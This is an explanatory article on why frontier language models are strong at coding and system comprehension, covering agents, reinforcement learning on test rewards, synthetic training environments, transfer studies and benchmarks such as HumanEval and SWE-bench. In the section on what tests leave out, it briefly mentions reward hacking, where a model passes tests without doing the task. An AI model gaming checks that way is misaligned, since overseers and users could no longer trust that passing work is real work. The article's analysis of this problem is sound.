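# Coding and system comprehension in frontier language models: why they count as a central strength, and how they are measured

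## What coding and system comprehension mean, and the claim about them

A language model is a program that produces text a fragment at a time, after training on a very large body of text. Frontier models are the most capable ones at a given date; at the end of 2026 the best known are Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini. Source code, the instructions that programmers write for a computer, is also text, and these models both read and write it. Coding means writing or changing source code. System comprehension means working out how existing software is built and how it behaves when it runs. People in the AI industry often describe coding, along with system comprehension, as the central strength of frontier models. Whether they are right depends on what counts as coding and what "central" means.

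### A bug, from report to merged fix

Suppose a clinic in Chicago lets patients book appointments through a web application. A patient books one for 7 p.m. on 3 February. The booking page shows the right date, but the confirmation email gives 4 February. The patient complains, and someone at the clinic files a bug report, a short description of what went wrong and how to reproduce it.

A programmer looks for the cause in the application's repository, which stores all the project's files and the history of every change to them. The database correctly records the appointment as 1 a.m. on 4 February in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which is six hours ahead of Chicago in winter. The booking page converts the time to the local zone before displaying it, but the email code passes the UTC time unconverted to a shared helper function that prints dates. Changing the helper to convert the time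 would fix the emails but make the invoices wrong, because the invoicing code uses the same helper and the clinic's accountants want UTC dates on invoices. So the programmer leaves the helper unchanged and adds a few lines to the email code that convert the time first.

The programmer then writes a unit test, a small program that runs one piece of code on a chosen input and checks the result. This test gives the email code a booking for 1 a.m. UTC on 4 February and fails unless the email shows 3 February. It fails on the old code and passes on the new code, and it stays in the repository to catch the fault if anyone reintroduces it. The new lines and the test together make up a patch, a proposed set of changes to a body of code. The programmer submits the patch as a pull request, a request for the project's maintainers to merge it into the official version. A maintainer reads it and points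 out that the code for reminder emails, in a different file, has the same fault, and that the repository already contains a function for converting time zones, so the programmer didn't need to write another. The programmer revises the patch, the tests pass, and the maintainer merges it.

### Four abilities in one repair

A function that converts UTC to Chicago time is short. The programmer knows the input and the expected output, and needs nothing else from the repository. A beginner with a manual could write it, and a test can check it in under a second, which is useful for training models as well as measuring them.

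Changing a large codebase (all of a project's code) takes much more. In a clinic's booking system, the invoices, the reminder emails and the existing conversion function all affect the repair, but none of them appears in the bug report. A patient person could read every file in that system, but Chromium, the code underneath Google's Chrome browser, has about 40 million lines. According to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026), a news summary of Google's release post, the Chrome team used Gemini 4 Argon to separate the core handling of webpages from an old folder of roughly 6 million lines, and finished months of restructuring in weeks. Google's engineers directed that work, so it is evidence more of what a team can do with the model than of what the model can do alone.

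Explaining how a system works doesn't produce any code. For example, a new colleague may ask why the invoices and the emails treat dates differently, and somebody has to give the true reason. People can explain a system without repairing it, or repair it without being able to explain it. One programmer may describe the system perfectly and never touch it, while another may find a working patch by trying things until the test passes, while misunderstanding the cause. Customers of AI companies do notice the ability to explain a system. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch post for that model, Silas Alberti of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, credits the model's "codebase understanding", among other things, for clearer test reports.

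Now suppose that after the merge, one patient in three still gets the wrong date. The code in the repository is correct, but the clinic's servers run three copies of the email program, and one of them never restarted, so it still runs the old version. Nobody can find that out by reading the repository. Diagnosing a running system means looking at logs, comparing processes, changing one thing and watching what happens. OpenAI describes a case from its own work. Sessions in Codex, its coding product, were running slowly in a test environment, and engineers used GPT-6 Astra to trace the slowness to the memory allocator, the component that gives a program memory as it runs. They switched to a different allocator, which cut the delay per turn by a factor of 25 but raised peak memory use by roughly 30%.

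An announcement that a model is good at "coding" may refer to any of these. Success at writing short functions is weak evidence of skill at diagnosis, because a model diagnosing a problem has to find most of the facts it needs, while a short-function task supplies them all.

### Model, agent and harness

A model on its own only produces text, so it cannot open the clinic's repository or run a test. For that it needs a harness, the program around a model that gives it tools, instructions and limits. The model writes a command, the harness runs it and feeds the result back as text, and the model writes the next command. A model that works in this loop, using the results to decide what to do next, is called an agent.

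Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, put this in mathematical form. They treat whatever the agent works on as a partially observable Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state after an action, a rule for what the agent gets to observe, and a reward, which is a number. The agent never receives the state itself. It has only the history

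h = (o₀, a₀, r₀, o₁, a₁, r₁, …, oₜ)

of observations o, actions a and rewards r so far. A policy assigns a probability to each possible next action given that history, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In the clinic, the state includes the fact that one email process is running old code. The observations are whatever the log files and commands happen to print. System comprehension, in these terms, is the inference from the history to the hidden state, and the reward can be as plain as 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they do not.

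The harness strongly affects results, which complicates any claim that a model can do X. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 79% with the standard harness and 97.7% with the provider's own. On long coding jobs, the weak point has been memory. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When the window filled up, older harnesses had the model summarise its work and continue from the summary. OpenAI explains that each summary could lose the details of why an earlier fix had failed. With GPT-6 Astra, Codex lets the model keep running notes and search the earlier windows.

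Harnesses also let one agent direct others. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes an experiment in which an Anthropic engineer gave Fable 5.2 an empty folder and asked it to design an operating system. The model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents, which wrote, tested and reviewed code for eight days. The resulting system boots on a laptop and has its own core, windows, an installer, and drivers for disk, keyboard and network. It is hard to say how much of this the model contributed and how much the harness did, and that division may be changing. Logan Kilpatrick, who leads Google AI Studio, argues in Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Google DeepMind's Logan Kilpatrick* that within about a year, models will absorb most of what harnesses do now.

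### Three readings of "central strength"

The absolute reading of the claim is that models code at a high level by a fixed standard for the work itself, independent of how other models perform. Such standards include whether the maintainer would merge the clinic patch, how long a skilled person would have needed for it, and whether the operating system boots. A ranking of models is not enough to support this reading, because the best model may still fail often. Fable 5.2, for example, leads the field on one coding benchmark in Anthropic's list with a score of 49.1%.

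The comparative reading is that models are better at coding than at other things, such as law, medicine or running a business. Testing this requires evidence from several fields on a common scale, and few such scales exist. Scores on different benchmarks aren't directly comparable because they depend on how hard the designers made the problems. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores about 98% on the hardest tier of a mathematics benchmark and 58% on a benchmark of command-line work, but this doesn't show that it is better at mathematics than at programming. It is more informative to compare a model with trained people in each field, or to sort tasks by how long they take those people.

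On the dependence reading, coding is central because many other uses depend on it. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* offers some support for this. Under data analysis, it describes a model that runs experiments on machine-learning systems and checks what each change did, and under design it mentions animations and educational videos made "in code". An accountant who asks for a forecast may never see the script that computed it. Google's products offer similar support. Antigravity is its platform for building software with agents, and Kilpatrick says this one harness now connects Search, the Gemini app and Google's cloud services.

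Shared machinery suggests that coding skill carries over to other tasks, but does not establish it. Better evidence would come from taking code away and seeing where else performance drops, or from training a model on more code and seeing where else it improves. Models can also do work through computer use, which depends much less on their coding. In computer use, a model operates ordinary programs through the screen as a person would, for example to fill in forms or update customer records. OpenAI promotes GPT-6 Astra heavily for this.

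The readings are independent. If a model codes very well but does mathematics even better, the absolute claim is true and the comparative one is false. A model could also be mediocre at programming even though nearly all its other uses depend on small scripts.

### What the companies claim

Anthropic comes closest to making the claim outright. In November 2026 it launched Fable 5.2 together with Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with fewer restrictions for approved users. On the product page, Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 as "setting a new bar in coding, finance, and the sciences" and lists coding first among its uses. Anthropic includes comprehension under coding, writing that the model takes on loosely defined problems across several repositories and, because it is more willing to question inherited conclusions, finds root causes that earlier models missed. When Anthropic launched Claude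 Fable 5 in June 2026, it also named software engineering first among the model's strengths, ahead of knowledge work, vision and scientific research.

The order in which Google lists its models' strengths varies by release. *Gemini 4 Argon*, the company's announcement of 30 September (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), introduced a model for "real-world coding, enterprise knowledge work and cyber defense". A second post by Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, opened the model to general use on 13 October and named developers first among its intended users. Two weeks later, Google introduced a stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon, and listed cybersecurity first. Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier* quotes Kavukcuoglu on Carbon running for days at tasks like "root-causing and patching subtle bugs across large codebases and low-level systems", which is about as direct a claim to system comprehension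 as any company made that autumn. By Carbon's general release in November, complex multi-step coding was first again, as International Business Times' *Google Launches Gemini 4 Carbon, Its 'Strongest Model' Yet* reports.

OpenAI fits the pattern least well. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, opens with professional work (slides, spreadsheets and documents that follow the conventions of a field), then turns to "cleaner code" and better-looking websites. Its strongest claim is about science, where OpenAI believes it has the best model in the world. In the earlier GPT-6 Astra launch, OpenAI called that model the best for software engineering to date, but listed computer use and browsing first.

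Most of these statements compare a model with its rivals or predecessors, so they are not direct evidence for or against any of the three readings. A few also make claims about absolute level. TechRadar's *'It feels like working with another staff-level engineer'* takes its title from a remark about Fable 5.2 by Tom Pritchard, an engineer at the retail software company Shopify. Staff engineer is a senior rank, but the remark comes from a customer whom Anthropic chose to quote. Kilpatrick's view that coding already feels like "narrow superintelligence" is both absolute and comparative, since it places the models far above people but only in one field. Ethan Mollick, whom thezvi quotes, prefers "jagged AGI" for Fable 5.2, meaning that it is near artificial general intelligence, the ability to do most mental work as well as people, but is much weaker at some tasks. Kilpatrick and Mollick both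 use the models a great deal, but neither offers his impression as a measurement.

Commercial interest also affects which skills companies put first. International Business Times notes that AI companies see their biggest near-term business opportunities in coding and autonomous agents. 9to5Google (2026) reported that in July 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told people to expect new versions of the smaller Gemini Flash models "with further progress in agentic coding, et cetera", and he named no other skill. His remark is good evidence that Google was putting effort into agentic coding, but much weaker evidence of how well its models did it.

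## Why training makes models good at code

In pretraining, a frontier model learns to predict each token (a word or a fragment of one) in a vast body of text from the tokens before it. In post-training, developers give the model worked examples to imitate, then use reinforcement learning, which means letting it attempt tasks and strengthening whatever led to success. Code suits both stages unusually well because programmers have published a great deal of it, along with a record of how they changed it, and a computer can check whether it works. Practice tasks are also cheap to make, and AI companies have commercial reasons to make a lot of them.

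### Public code and its history

Developers put more code into pretraining than they used to. Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) report in *To Code, or Not To Code?* that code made up 4.5% of the data for Meta's Llama 2 and 17% for Llama 3. To measure the effect of code's share, they trained six small models from scratch on 200 billion tokens each, varying the share from 0% to 100%. Scores on writing short Python functions rose linearly with the share. The model with no code scored zero, and the all-code model scored 2.6 times as high as the one with 25%.

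Programmers publish records of how they solved problems, as well as finished source files. On GitHub, which hosts most of the projects in these studies, a pull request often links a description of a problem to the patch that the maintainers accepted and the tests that came with it. Together these amount to an exam question with a model answer and a marking scheme, although nobody wrote them as teaching material. Lawyers and doctors also solve hard problems, but they rarely publish the problem, the solution and a way of checking it together.

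In *SWE-RL*, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues at Meta (2025) tested how much a model could learn from this record alone. They collected GitHub's public activity from January 2015 to August 2024, copied 4.6 million repositories and obtained about 11 million usable pull requests. From these they selected bug fixes linked to a written report. They then trained Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), to reproduce the fixes. They ran no code during training. Instead, they rewarded the model for how closely the text of its patch matched the human one, on a scale from 0 to 1, and gave it −1 if the patch was in the wrong format.

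The trained model solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real GitHub issues graded by tests, but it generated 500 candidate patches per issue and submitted the best-ranked one. A simpler and more informative comparison in the same study gave each model the right files and one attempt. The original model fixed 5.4% of the issues and the trained one fixed 34.8%. Much of this gain came from learning to format edits properly, since only 12% of the original model's edits were in the required format. A third version, which imitated worked examples instead of learning from rewards, got the format right as often as the reward-trained model and fixed 29.6%. The reward-trained model's lead of about five points over this version is better evidence that it improved at repairing code.

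Wei and colleagues acknowledge that similarity to a human patch is a crude reward, because it penalises patches that work equally well but look different. When they tried rewarding only exact matches, the average reward stayed near zero throughout training, since there are usually many ways to fix a bug.

### Learning from test results

Running the patch avoids this problem and produces a verifiable reward, a training signal computed by an automatic check. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao et al., 2025) uses the simplest version, in which a program scores 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise.

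One widely used way of learning from such rewards is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each attempt with other attempts at the same task. Suppose the clinic's time-zone bug is a training task. The training system gives the model the bug report and the repository, and has it make eight separate attempts. These differ because the model chooses its tokens partly at random. The system then runs hidden tests on each result. The new email test has to pass, and so do the existing tests for invoices. Say two attempts pass, so that two rewards are 1 and six are 0. The mean μ and the standard deviation σ are

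μ = 2/8 = 0.25

σ = √[(2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²) / 8] = √0.1875 ≈ 0.433

Each attempt then gets an advantage A, which is its reward r measured against the group:

A = (r − μ) / σ

A pass gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and a failure gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. The advantages add up to zero, so the two passes together count as much as the six failures.

The last step is to update the model. For each token in an attempt, let ρ be its probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote it. Training adjusts the parameters to raise the average of

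min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where "clip" keeps ρ between the two limits. Tokens from passing attempts become more likely and tokens from failing attempts less likely. Cheng and colleagues set ε to 0.2, so once a token in a passing attempt is 1.2 times as likely as before, making it likelier still earns nothing more from that batch. This stops a few lucky attempts from changing the model too much. The older method, PPO, trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. As Li and colleagues explain, GRPO uses the group's mean instead, which saves memory and computation.

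Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, including tokens that contributed nothing. If a passing attempt opened an irrelevant file, the tokens that opened it also get +1.73. But useless steps appear in failing attempts too, so over many tasks their positive and negative advantages tend to cancel, while steps that lead to passing become more likely.

How much a pass or a failure counts depends on how rare it is within its group:

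| Passes out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none occur | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none occur |

In the first and last rows every reward equals the mean, so r − μ is zero for every attempt. (In practice the formula adds a tiny constant to σ to avoid dividing zero by zero.) With all the advantages at zero, the update doesn't strengthen or weaken anything, so the model learns nothing from a task it always solves or never solves.

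Hard tasks often produce such groups. If each attempt passes with probability q, all eight get the same result with probability q⁸ + (1 − q)⁸. This is 43% for a task with a 10% pass rate and 66% for one with a 5% pass rate, according to *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026). Developers therefore sort tasks by difficulty beforehand. Cheng and colleagues had a weak model and a strong one try every task 16 times, and discarded any task that the weak model solved at least 15 times or the strong one never solved. A task can also stop being useful as the model improves, so developers keep needing harder ones.

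Partial credit lets a model learn more from hard tasks. Mehta and colleagues, at the data company Surge AI, set the reward to the fraction of requested checks that pass, but reduce it to zero if the patch breaks any existing test. A patch that passes 3 of 12 checks earns 0.25, while one that passes all 12 but breaks one of a hundred existing tests earns nothing. In the clinic example, a patch that fixed the emails by changing the shared date helper would earn zero under this rule.

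Few fields have a check as easy as running a test. For science questions, Cheng and colleagues had to use a second language model to judge whether an answer meant the same as the reference answer. Its verdicts were noisy, so they filtered those questions more strictly, keeping 3,600 of 232,000, compared with 18,100 of about 32,000 programming problems. But mathematics has checkable answers too, so checkability alone can't explain why a model would be better at code than at mathematics. Checkable answers may not even be essential. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) describes small models that trained on ordinary chat prompts, with a reward model (a model that predicts which answers people would prefer) scoring their answers. They improved at mathematics and code almost as much as models trained on mathematics with checked answers.

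### Practice tasks in bulk

A training task for an agent needs an environment as well as a question and an answer. The environment is a sealed copy of the project, with the right versions of everything the project depends on, in which the agent can run commands and a script can test the result. Setting one up by hand can be slow. *MEnvAgent* (2026) describes how researchers dealt with this. SWE-Gym, an early collection, relied on manual curation, which kept it small. SWE-smith reused a limited number of working environments and planted bugs in them automatically, so one environment could supply many tasks. SWE-mirror went back to real bugs, reproducing reported issues inside sealed environments.

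In 2026 the collections became much larger, mainly because agents took over the setup. *SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) began with 33.3 million pull requests from 2021 to 2025 and filtered them to about a million. For each one, a language model separates the changes to the tests from the fix itself. A building agent then installs the project and writes a test script, which must fail on the buggy version and pass on the fixed one. If it doesn't, the agent tries again. On pull requests set aside for checking, these retries raised the success rate from 82.6% to 94%.

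A script can meet that condition without testing anything, for example by searching the source file for the text of the fix. So the language model that runs the pipeline also inspects each script and rejects those that never run the code. On a trial set of 320 pull requests, Claude Opus 4.5 built scripts that distinguished the two versions 85% of the time, but only 78% of the time without such a shortcut. The final collection has 807,693 tasks from nearly 53,000 repositories. Python, JavaScript and TypeScript account for almost half.

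Chen and colleagues, most of whom work on Alibaba's Qwen models, first had one model attempt the tasks and trained another on the transcripts of 500,000 successful attempts. The second model's score rose from 50.3% to over 61% on SWE-bench Verified, and from about 31% to over 46% on a version covering several programming languages. They then used the tasks for reinforcement learning on a smaller model, and its score on the multi-language version rose from about 32% to 42%.

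Training on the transcripts may also help with system comprehension. Developers often train a model to predict only the actions in a transcript, but this model also learned to predict the output of each command, such as error messages, file contents and test results. Predicting an error message well requires some grasp of what the program does when it runs. Chen and colleagues hoped to produce a "coding world model" this way, but their reported scores are for fixing issues and don't show how much comprehension improved.

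Other groups have built collections in similar ways. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Immersion in the GitHub Universe*, turned 6 million pull requests into 100,000 checked tasks, using separate agents to set up the environment, write the tests and describe the problem. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on the model of that name, describes over 10,000 environments in nine programming languages. *daVinci-Env* (2026) is unusual in giving costs. Building 45,320 Python environments cost $891,000, or about $20 each. Having models attempt the tasks and selecting those of suitable difficulty cost another $576,000 and left roughly 9,000. The total is about $160 for each environment kept, which is still cheap compared with an expert's time. Performance kept improving as the number of tasks grew, with no sign of levelling off.

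The tasks have also grown larger. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) presents RepoFactory, in which an agent must rebuild an entire project from a written specification without seeing the original. Eligible projects have at least five source files and fewer than 40,000 lines of Python.

Published scores from training on such tasks have risen quickly. On SWE-bench Verified, a SWE-Gym model with 32 billion parameters reached 32.0%. SWE-RL reached 41.0%, and within months *R2E-Gym* (2025), which creates tasks synthetically, reported 51%. Alibaba's much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking reached 75.3% in early 2026. These models differ in size, harness and number of attempts, so only part of the rise can be due to the training tasks. Comparisons of the same model before and after training are better evidence of the tasks' effect, and they usually show gains of 10 to 15 points.

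A small collection of tasks can also work if experts write them. Mehta and colleagues trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a trillion-parameter model, on 1,000 changes to real repositories and 700 command-line tasks. It improved on all six benchmarks tested. Its score rose from 31.0% to 43.4% on DeepSWE, which asks for new features in existing projects, and from 67.4% to 82.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks. On SWE-Marathon, where agents build complete systems over several hours, it went from one success in 20 to five in 20. Surge AI, which collected the training tasks, sells training data and so has a stake in this result, and most of the scores come from a single run. But four of the six benchmarks came out after the tasks were collected, which makes it unlikely that the model had trained on the answers.

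Commercial demand, the last proposed cause, is harder to isolate because companies reveal little about where their training effort goes. Chen and colleagues note that other developers have built tens or hundreds of thousands of software environments without disclosing how. Still, a business has grown up around supplying such tasks, and Google's chief executive singled out agentic coding in describing the company's plans. Most openly published work on this kind of reinforcement learning also trains on a single field, usually code or mathematics, according to *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026). Models' lead in code may therefore partly reflect how much people have invested in it, and could shrink if they invested as much in other fields.

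### Does code in pretraining help with anything else?

If coding is central because other abilities depend on it, training on code should improve those abilities too. For several years, many developers believed that it did, based on indirect evidence. Models trained on a lot of code seemed to reason better, but they usually differed from older models in many other ways.

Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024), in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, tested whether training on code helps models keep track of a changing situation. They gave models a description of seven boxes and their contents, followed by up to twelve changes, such as removing the car from Box 0 and putting a plane in it, and asked what each box held at the end. The task resembles following the value of a variable through a program, so they expected code to help. They compared ordinary models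 with versions of the same models trained further on code. The code versions of Llama 2 with 13 and 70 billion parameters did clearly better, as did the code version of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The smallest Llama 2 and a Gemma model gained little. Extra training on mathematics brought no consistent benefit, though most of the mathematics data sets were far smaller than the code data sets.

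Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) point out in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* that the code versions in comparisons like these had received more training altogether, so the extra data might have helped whether or not it was code. They trained their own models from scratch, each with 374 million parameters. In one series they kept the total amount of data fixed, so more code meant less English. In the other they added code to a fixed amount of English and compared the results with English-only models trained on the same total amount of data. More code improved arithmetic and tasks whose output has a formal structure, such as translating a sentence into logical notation, but it could worsen performance on grammar and on facts about the world.

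Aryabumi and colleagues reported more positive results. In their six-model experiment, reasoning in ordinary language was best with 25% code, at 3.4% above the model with none, but world knowledge was 3.4% lower at 25% code and 31% lower at 75%. The order of training made a bigger difference to reasoning. A model trained on code for 200 billion tokens and then mostly on text for another 200 billion scored 8.8% higher on reasoning than one trained on 400 billion tokens of text. The pattern held in models up to 2.8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) pooled results from existing models and found a similar best share of code for language tasks, 15% to 25%.

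The largest re-test found evidence against the general claim. In *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) assembled about 10 trillion tokens and separated standalone programs from text that mixes code with explanation, such as notebooks and question-and-answer pages. They then removed only the standalone programs and replaced them with more of everything else. The model trained with the programs was much better at programming but 14% worse at mathematics on average. It scored almost the same on easy school problems and 47% lower on olympiad problems.

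The model without programs got more of everything else, including mathematics, so the experiment measures what is lost when code replaces other data. It doesn't quite show that code itself harms mathematical ability. It does offer a good explanation for the conflict with the earlier results, which is that the earlier gains may have come largely from explanations written alongside code. Aryabumi and colleagues counted web formats such as HTML and Markdown as code, and these contain plenty of ordinary prose. Zhao and colleagues kept such mixed material in both of their models, and the benefit of code to reasoning disappeared.

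Two studies link code in the training data to lower scores on HellaSwag and PIQA, tests that rely partly on common sense about the physical world. Zhao and colleagues found slightly lower scores on both when the data included standalone code. In *The Magic Correlations* (2026), scores on both tests fell as the share of code rose, with correlations of −0.94 and −0.77 in a one-billion-parameter model, while scores on a test of social reasoning rose. The study compared only three shares, all between 25% and 45%, so the correlations are weak evidence about models trained on much less code.

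The benefit to structured output looks more secure, and it matters directly for agents, which call tools by writing short, strictly formatted messages full of braces, quotation marks and colons. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026) argues that training on a lot of code makes such messages easier to produce, because these symbols are common in code and rare in prose, and because brackets in code almost always balance. If so, training on code also helps agents that book flights or search a customer database.

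### Does practice on code carry over?

Reinforcement learning could transfer differently from pretraining, since it rewards ways of working as well as knowledge. Wei and colleagues tested their bug-fixing model on other tasks, and its score on a standard set of mathematics problems rose from 63.2% to 73.7%. Most of that gain came from formatting. When they also accepted answers in a second format, the original model scored 70.9%, which reduced the improvement to 2.8 points. The score on a broad test of knowledge barely changed, from 86.5% to 86.8%. The model improved more at working out what a short program does without running it. Given the program's output, it named a suitable input 71.6% of the time, up from 60.5%.

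Cheng and colleagues took 3,000 tasks from each of six fields, trained separate models on each set, and tested every model on all six fields. Performance on mathematics, programming and science improved even when the training came from another field. Performance on logic puzzles, questions about tables, and predicting what a program does improved substantially only with training on the same kind of task. They suggest that pretraining had already covered mathematics, code and science heavily, so almost any further training brought out what the models had already learned.

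In this experiment, practice at writing programs did little to help models predict how programs behave, while Wei and colleagues found that practice at repairing programs helped quite a lot. The studies differ in model size, type of practice and rewards, so the comparison isn't conclusive. But it would be unsafe to assume that a model trained to write code will understand running systems equally well.

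Training on mathematics may transfer to other skills, including coding, better than training on code does. *Falcon-H1R* (2026) reports separate training runs that began from the same model. Training on code raised its coding score from 64.6 to 70.8, but its mathematics score fell from 79.6 to 79.2 and its science score from 60.4 to 59.7. Training on mathematics raised all three scores, with coding reaching 68.6. In pretraining, Zhao and colleagues also found that mathematics data helped a lot with competitive programming, though it lowered scores on tests of predicting what code does.

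These experiments mostly use single questions with short answers. Agents work over many steps, and the habits they learn in that work may transfer more widely. Mehta and colleagues compared their model's attempts before and after training. Before training, a typical failed attempt on DeepSWE already passed 86% of the tests for the new feature. It failed because the model had missed a requirement, tested only the cases its own code handled, broken something that used to work, or relied on an assumption it never checked. On the newly solved tasks they examined, the trained model avoided these mistakes. Office work requires the same habits, and an earlier experiment by the same group suggests that they transfer. Practice on long office tasks with no programming raised a model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of larger repairs, from 20.5% to 26.3%. Whether practice on code improves office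 work as much is less clear, and *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) still describes transfer between fields as "actively debated".

### What tests leave out

The reward that makes code easy to train on can also narrow what a model learns. Of the two passing patches among the clinic's eight attempts, one might use the repository's existing function for converting time zones, while the other adds a second function that does the same job. The maintainer would object to the second patch because somebody would have to keep both functions correct. But both patches pass the tests and get +1.73, so training reinforces the needless duplication as much as the cleaner solution. A model may also find ways to pass the tests without doing the task, which is called reward hacking.

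The choice of training tasks also adds bias. RepoFactory leaves out projects that need a graphical interface, an outside service, network access or special hardware, because these are hard to run in a sealed copy. Plenty of real software needs at least one of them. The clinic's last fault, the email process that nobody had restarted, would never appear in a data set of repositories. Automatic construction also leaves mistakes in the tests. Chen and colleagues found that some of their tests didn't match the task description, so they could reject a correct patch or accept an incorrect one.

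People can test more than they usually do, so none of this is a fixed limit of verifiable rewards. Surge's rule against breaking existing tests covers one thing a maintainer cares about, and a specification could require that a patch reuse existing functions. GLM-5's developers extended testing beyond software with an environment for making slides, in which a program displays each slide and checks its layout. But somebody has to think of each requirement in advance and turn it into a check. A design is good partly because people can easily make changes that nobody has asked for yet, and a test suite written today will miss most of that.

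Developers can also reward qualities that tests don't measure by using a reward model, which learns from people's preferences between answers. *Where and What to Reward?* compared reward models with automatic verifiers on open-ended prompts, where no answer is simply correct. Improvement levelled off in models trained with a verifier, whatever prompts they practised on, while models trained with a reward model kept improving, and improved more when the practice prompts were more open-ended. This supports the worry that checkable rewards alone improve judgment less than other skills, but only indirectly, because the experiment used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, gave them one turn to answer, and didn't test software design. People may also prefer a design that looks tidy to one that will still be easy to change in two years, and a reward model would learn that preference.

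## Benchmarks graded by running tests

The automatic checks used to reward a model in training can also be used to evaluate it. In most coding benchmarks, a model writes code, a program runs hidden tests on it, and the score is the share of tasks on which every test passes. Grading costs very little and needs no expert, and AI companies report these scores at most model launches. The scores are harder to interpret, because the tests can be wrong and the answers are often public.

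### HumanEval and pass@k

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval to test Codex, a relative of GPT-3 trained on Python files from GitHub. OpenAI later reused the name Codex for its coding product. HumanEval has 164 short problems. For each one, the model is given the first line of a function and a description of what the function should do, and it writes the rest. A program then runs tests on the result, an average of 7.7 per problem.

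The team wrote the problems by hand because solutions to many published exercises were already on GitHub, the source of Codex's training data. Contamination, the presence of benchmark tasks or their solutions in training data, was therefore a concern from the start. Grading code by running tests was also fairly new. Researchers had mostly scored generated code by how closely it resembled a reference answer, the same crude measure that SWE-RL used as a reward. But Codex's wrong answers often resembled the reference more closely than its correct ones did.

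A model can give a different answer each time, so a score has to state how many attempts it allows. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem passes. To estimate it, the team generated n attempts per problem (200 in their experiments), counted the number c that passed, and computed

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The denominator counts all possible groups of k attempts, and the numerator counts the groups in which every attempt failed. The benchmark score is the average over all problems.

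Suppose a model makes 10 attempts at one problem and 3 of them pass. Then

pass@1 = 1 − C(7, 1)/C(10, 1) = 1 − 7/10 = 0.30

pass@5 = 1 − C(7, 5)/C(10, 5) = 1 − 21/252 ≈ 0.92

The team rejected the simpler method of computing 1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83 from the observed pass rate of 0.3, because that estimate is biased and comes out too low on average.

The 12-billion-parameter Codex model solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100 attempts each, while GPT-3 solved none. The gain from repeated attempts comes from problems that the model rarely solves. Codex's code for adding 1 to every number in a list was correct nine times out of ten, but its code for reversing a simple letter-shuffling cipher was correct only once in 200 attempts. At that rate, 100 attempts still give a 39% chance of at least one success.

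However, pass@100 reflects practical use only if something can pick out the right answer. A version of Codex trained further on complete functions solved 77.5% of the problems when tests chose among 100 answers, but 44.5% when it submitted the answer to which it gave the highest average probability. Most later benchmarks report pass@1, which is closer to what a programmer gets when asking for one piece of code.

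### How a merged pull request becomes a task

A HumanEval problem contains everything a model needs to solve it. SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can repair whole projects. Its tasks come from resolved issues (bug reports and requests) in 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, along with the pull requests that resolved them. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, counts 2,294 tasks. Django, a toolkit for building websites, accounts for 850 of them, so more than a third of the score depends on a single project.

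If the clinic's repository were public, its time-zone fix could become a task too. The benchmark's makers would restore the code to its state just before the merge, when the emails still showed the wrong date. They would give the model that code and the text of the bug report, but withhold the merged patch (known as the gold patch) and its tests. After the model finished editing, a program would run tests that had failed on the old code, such as the new email test, and tests that had passed on it, such as those for invoices. The task would count as solved only if all of these tests passed.

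The project's developers wrote all of this material for one another. An issue may make sense only to someone who has read the long discussion below it. A test that came with a patch checks that patch, because its author had no reason to allow for other ways of fixing the bug.

OpenAI tried to remove the worst problems. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems for over-specific tests, vague descriptions, and tests whose results depended on the operating system or Python version. In August 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that passed this review. It soon became the standard coding score in launch announcements.

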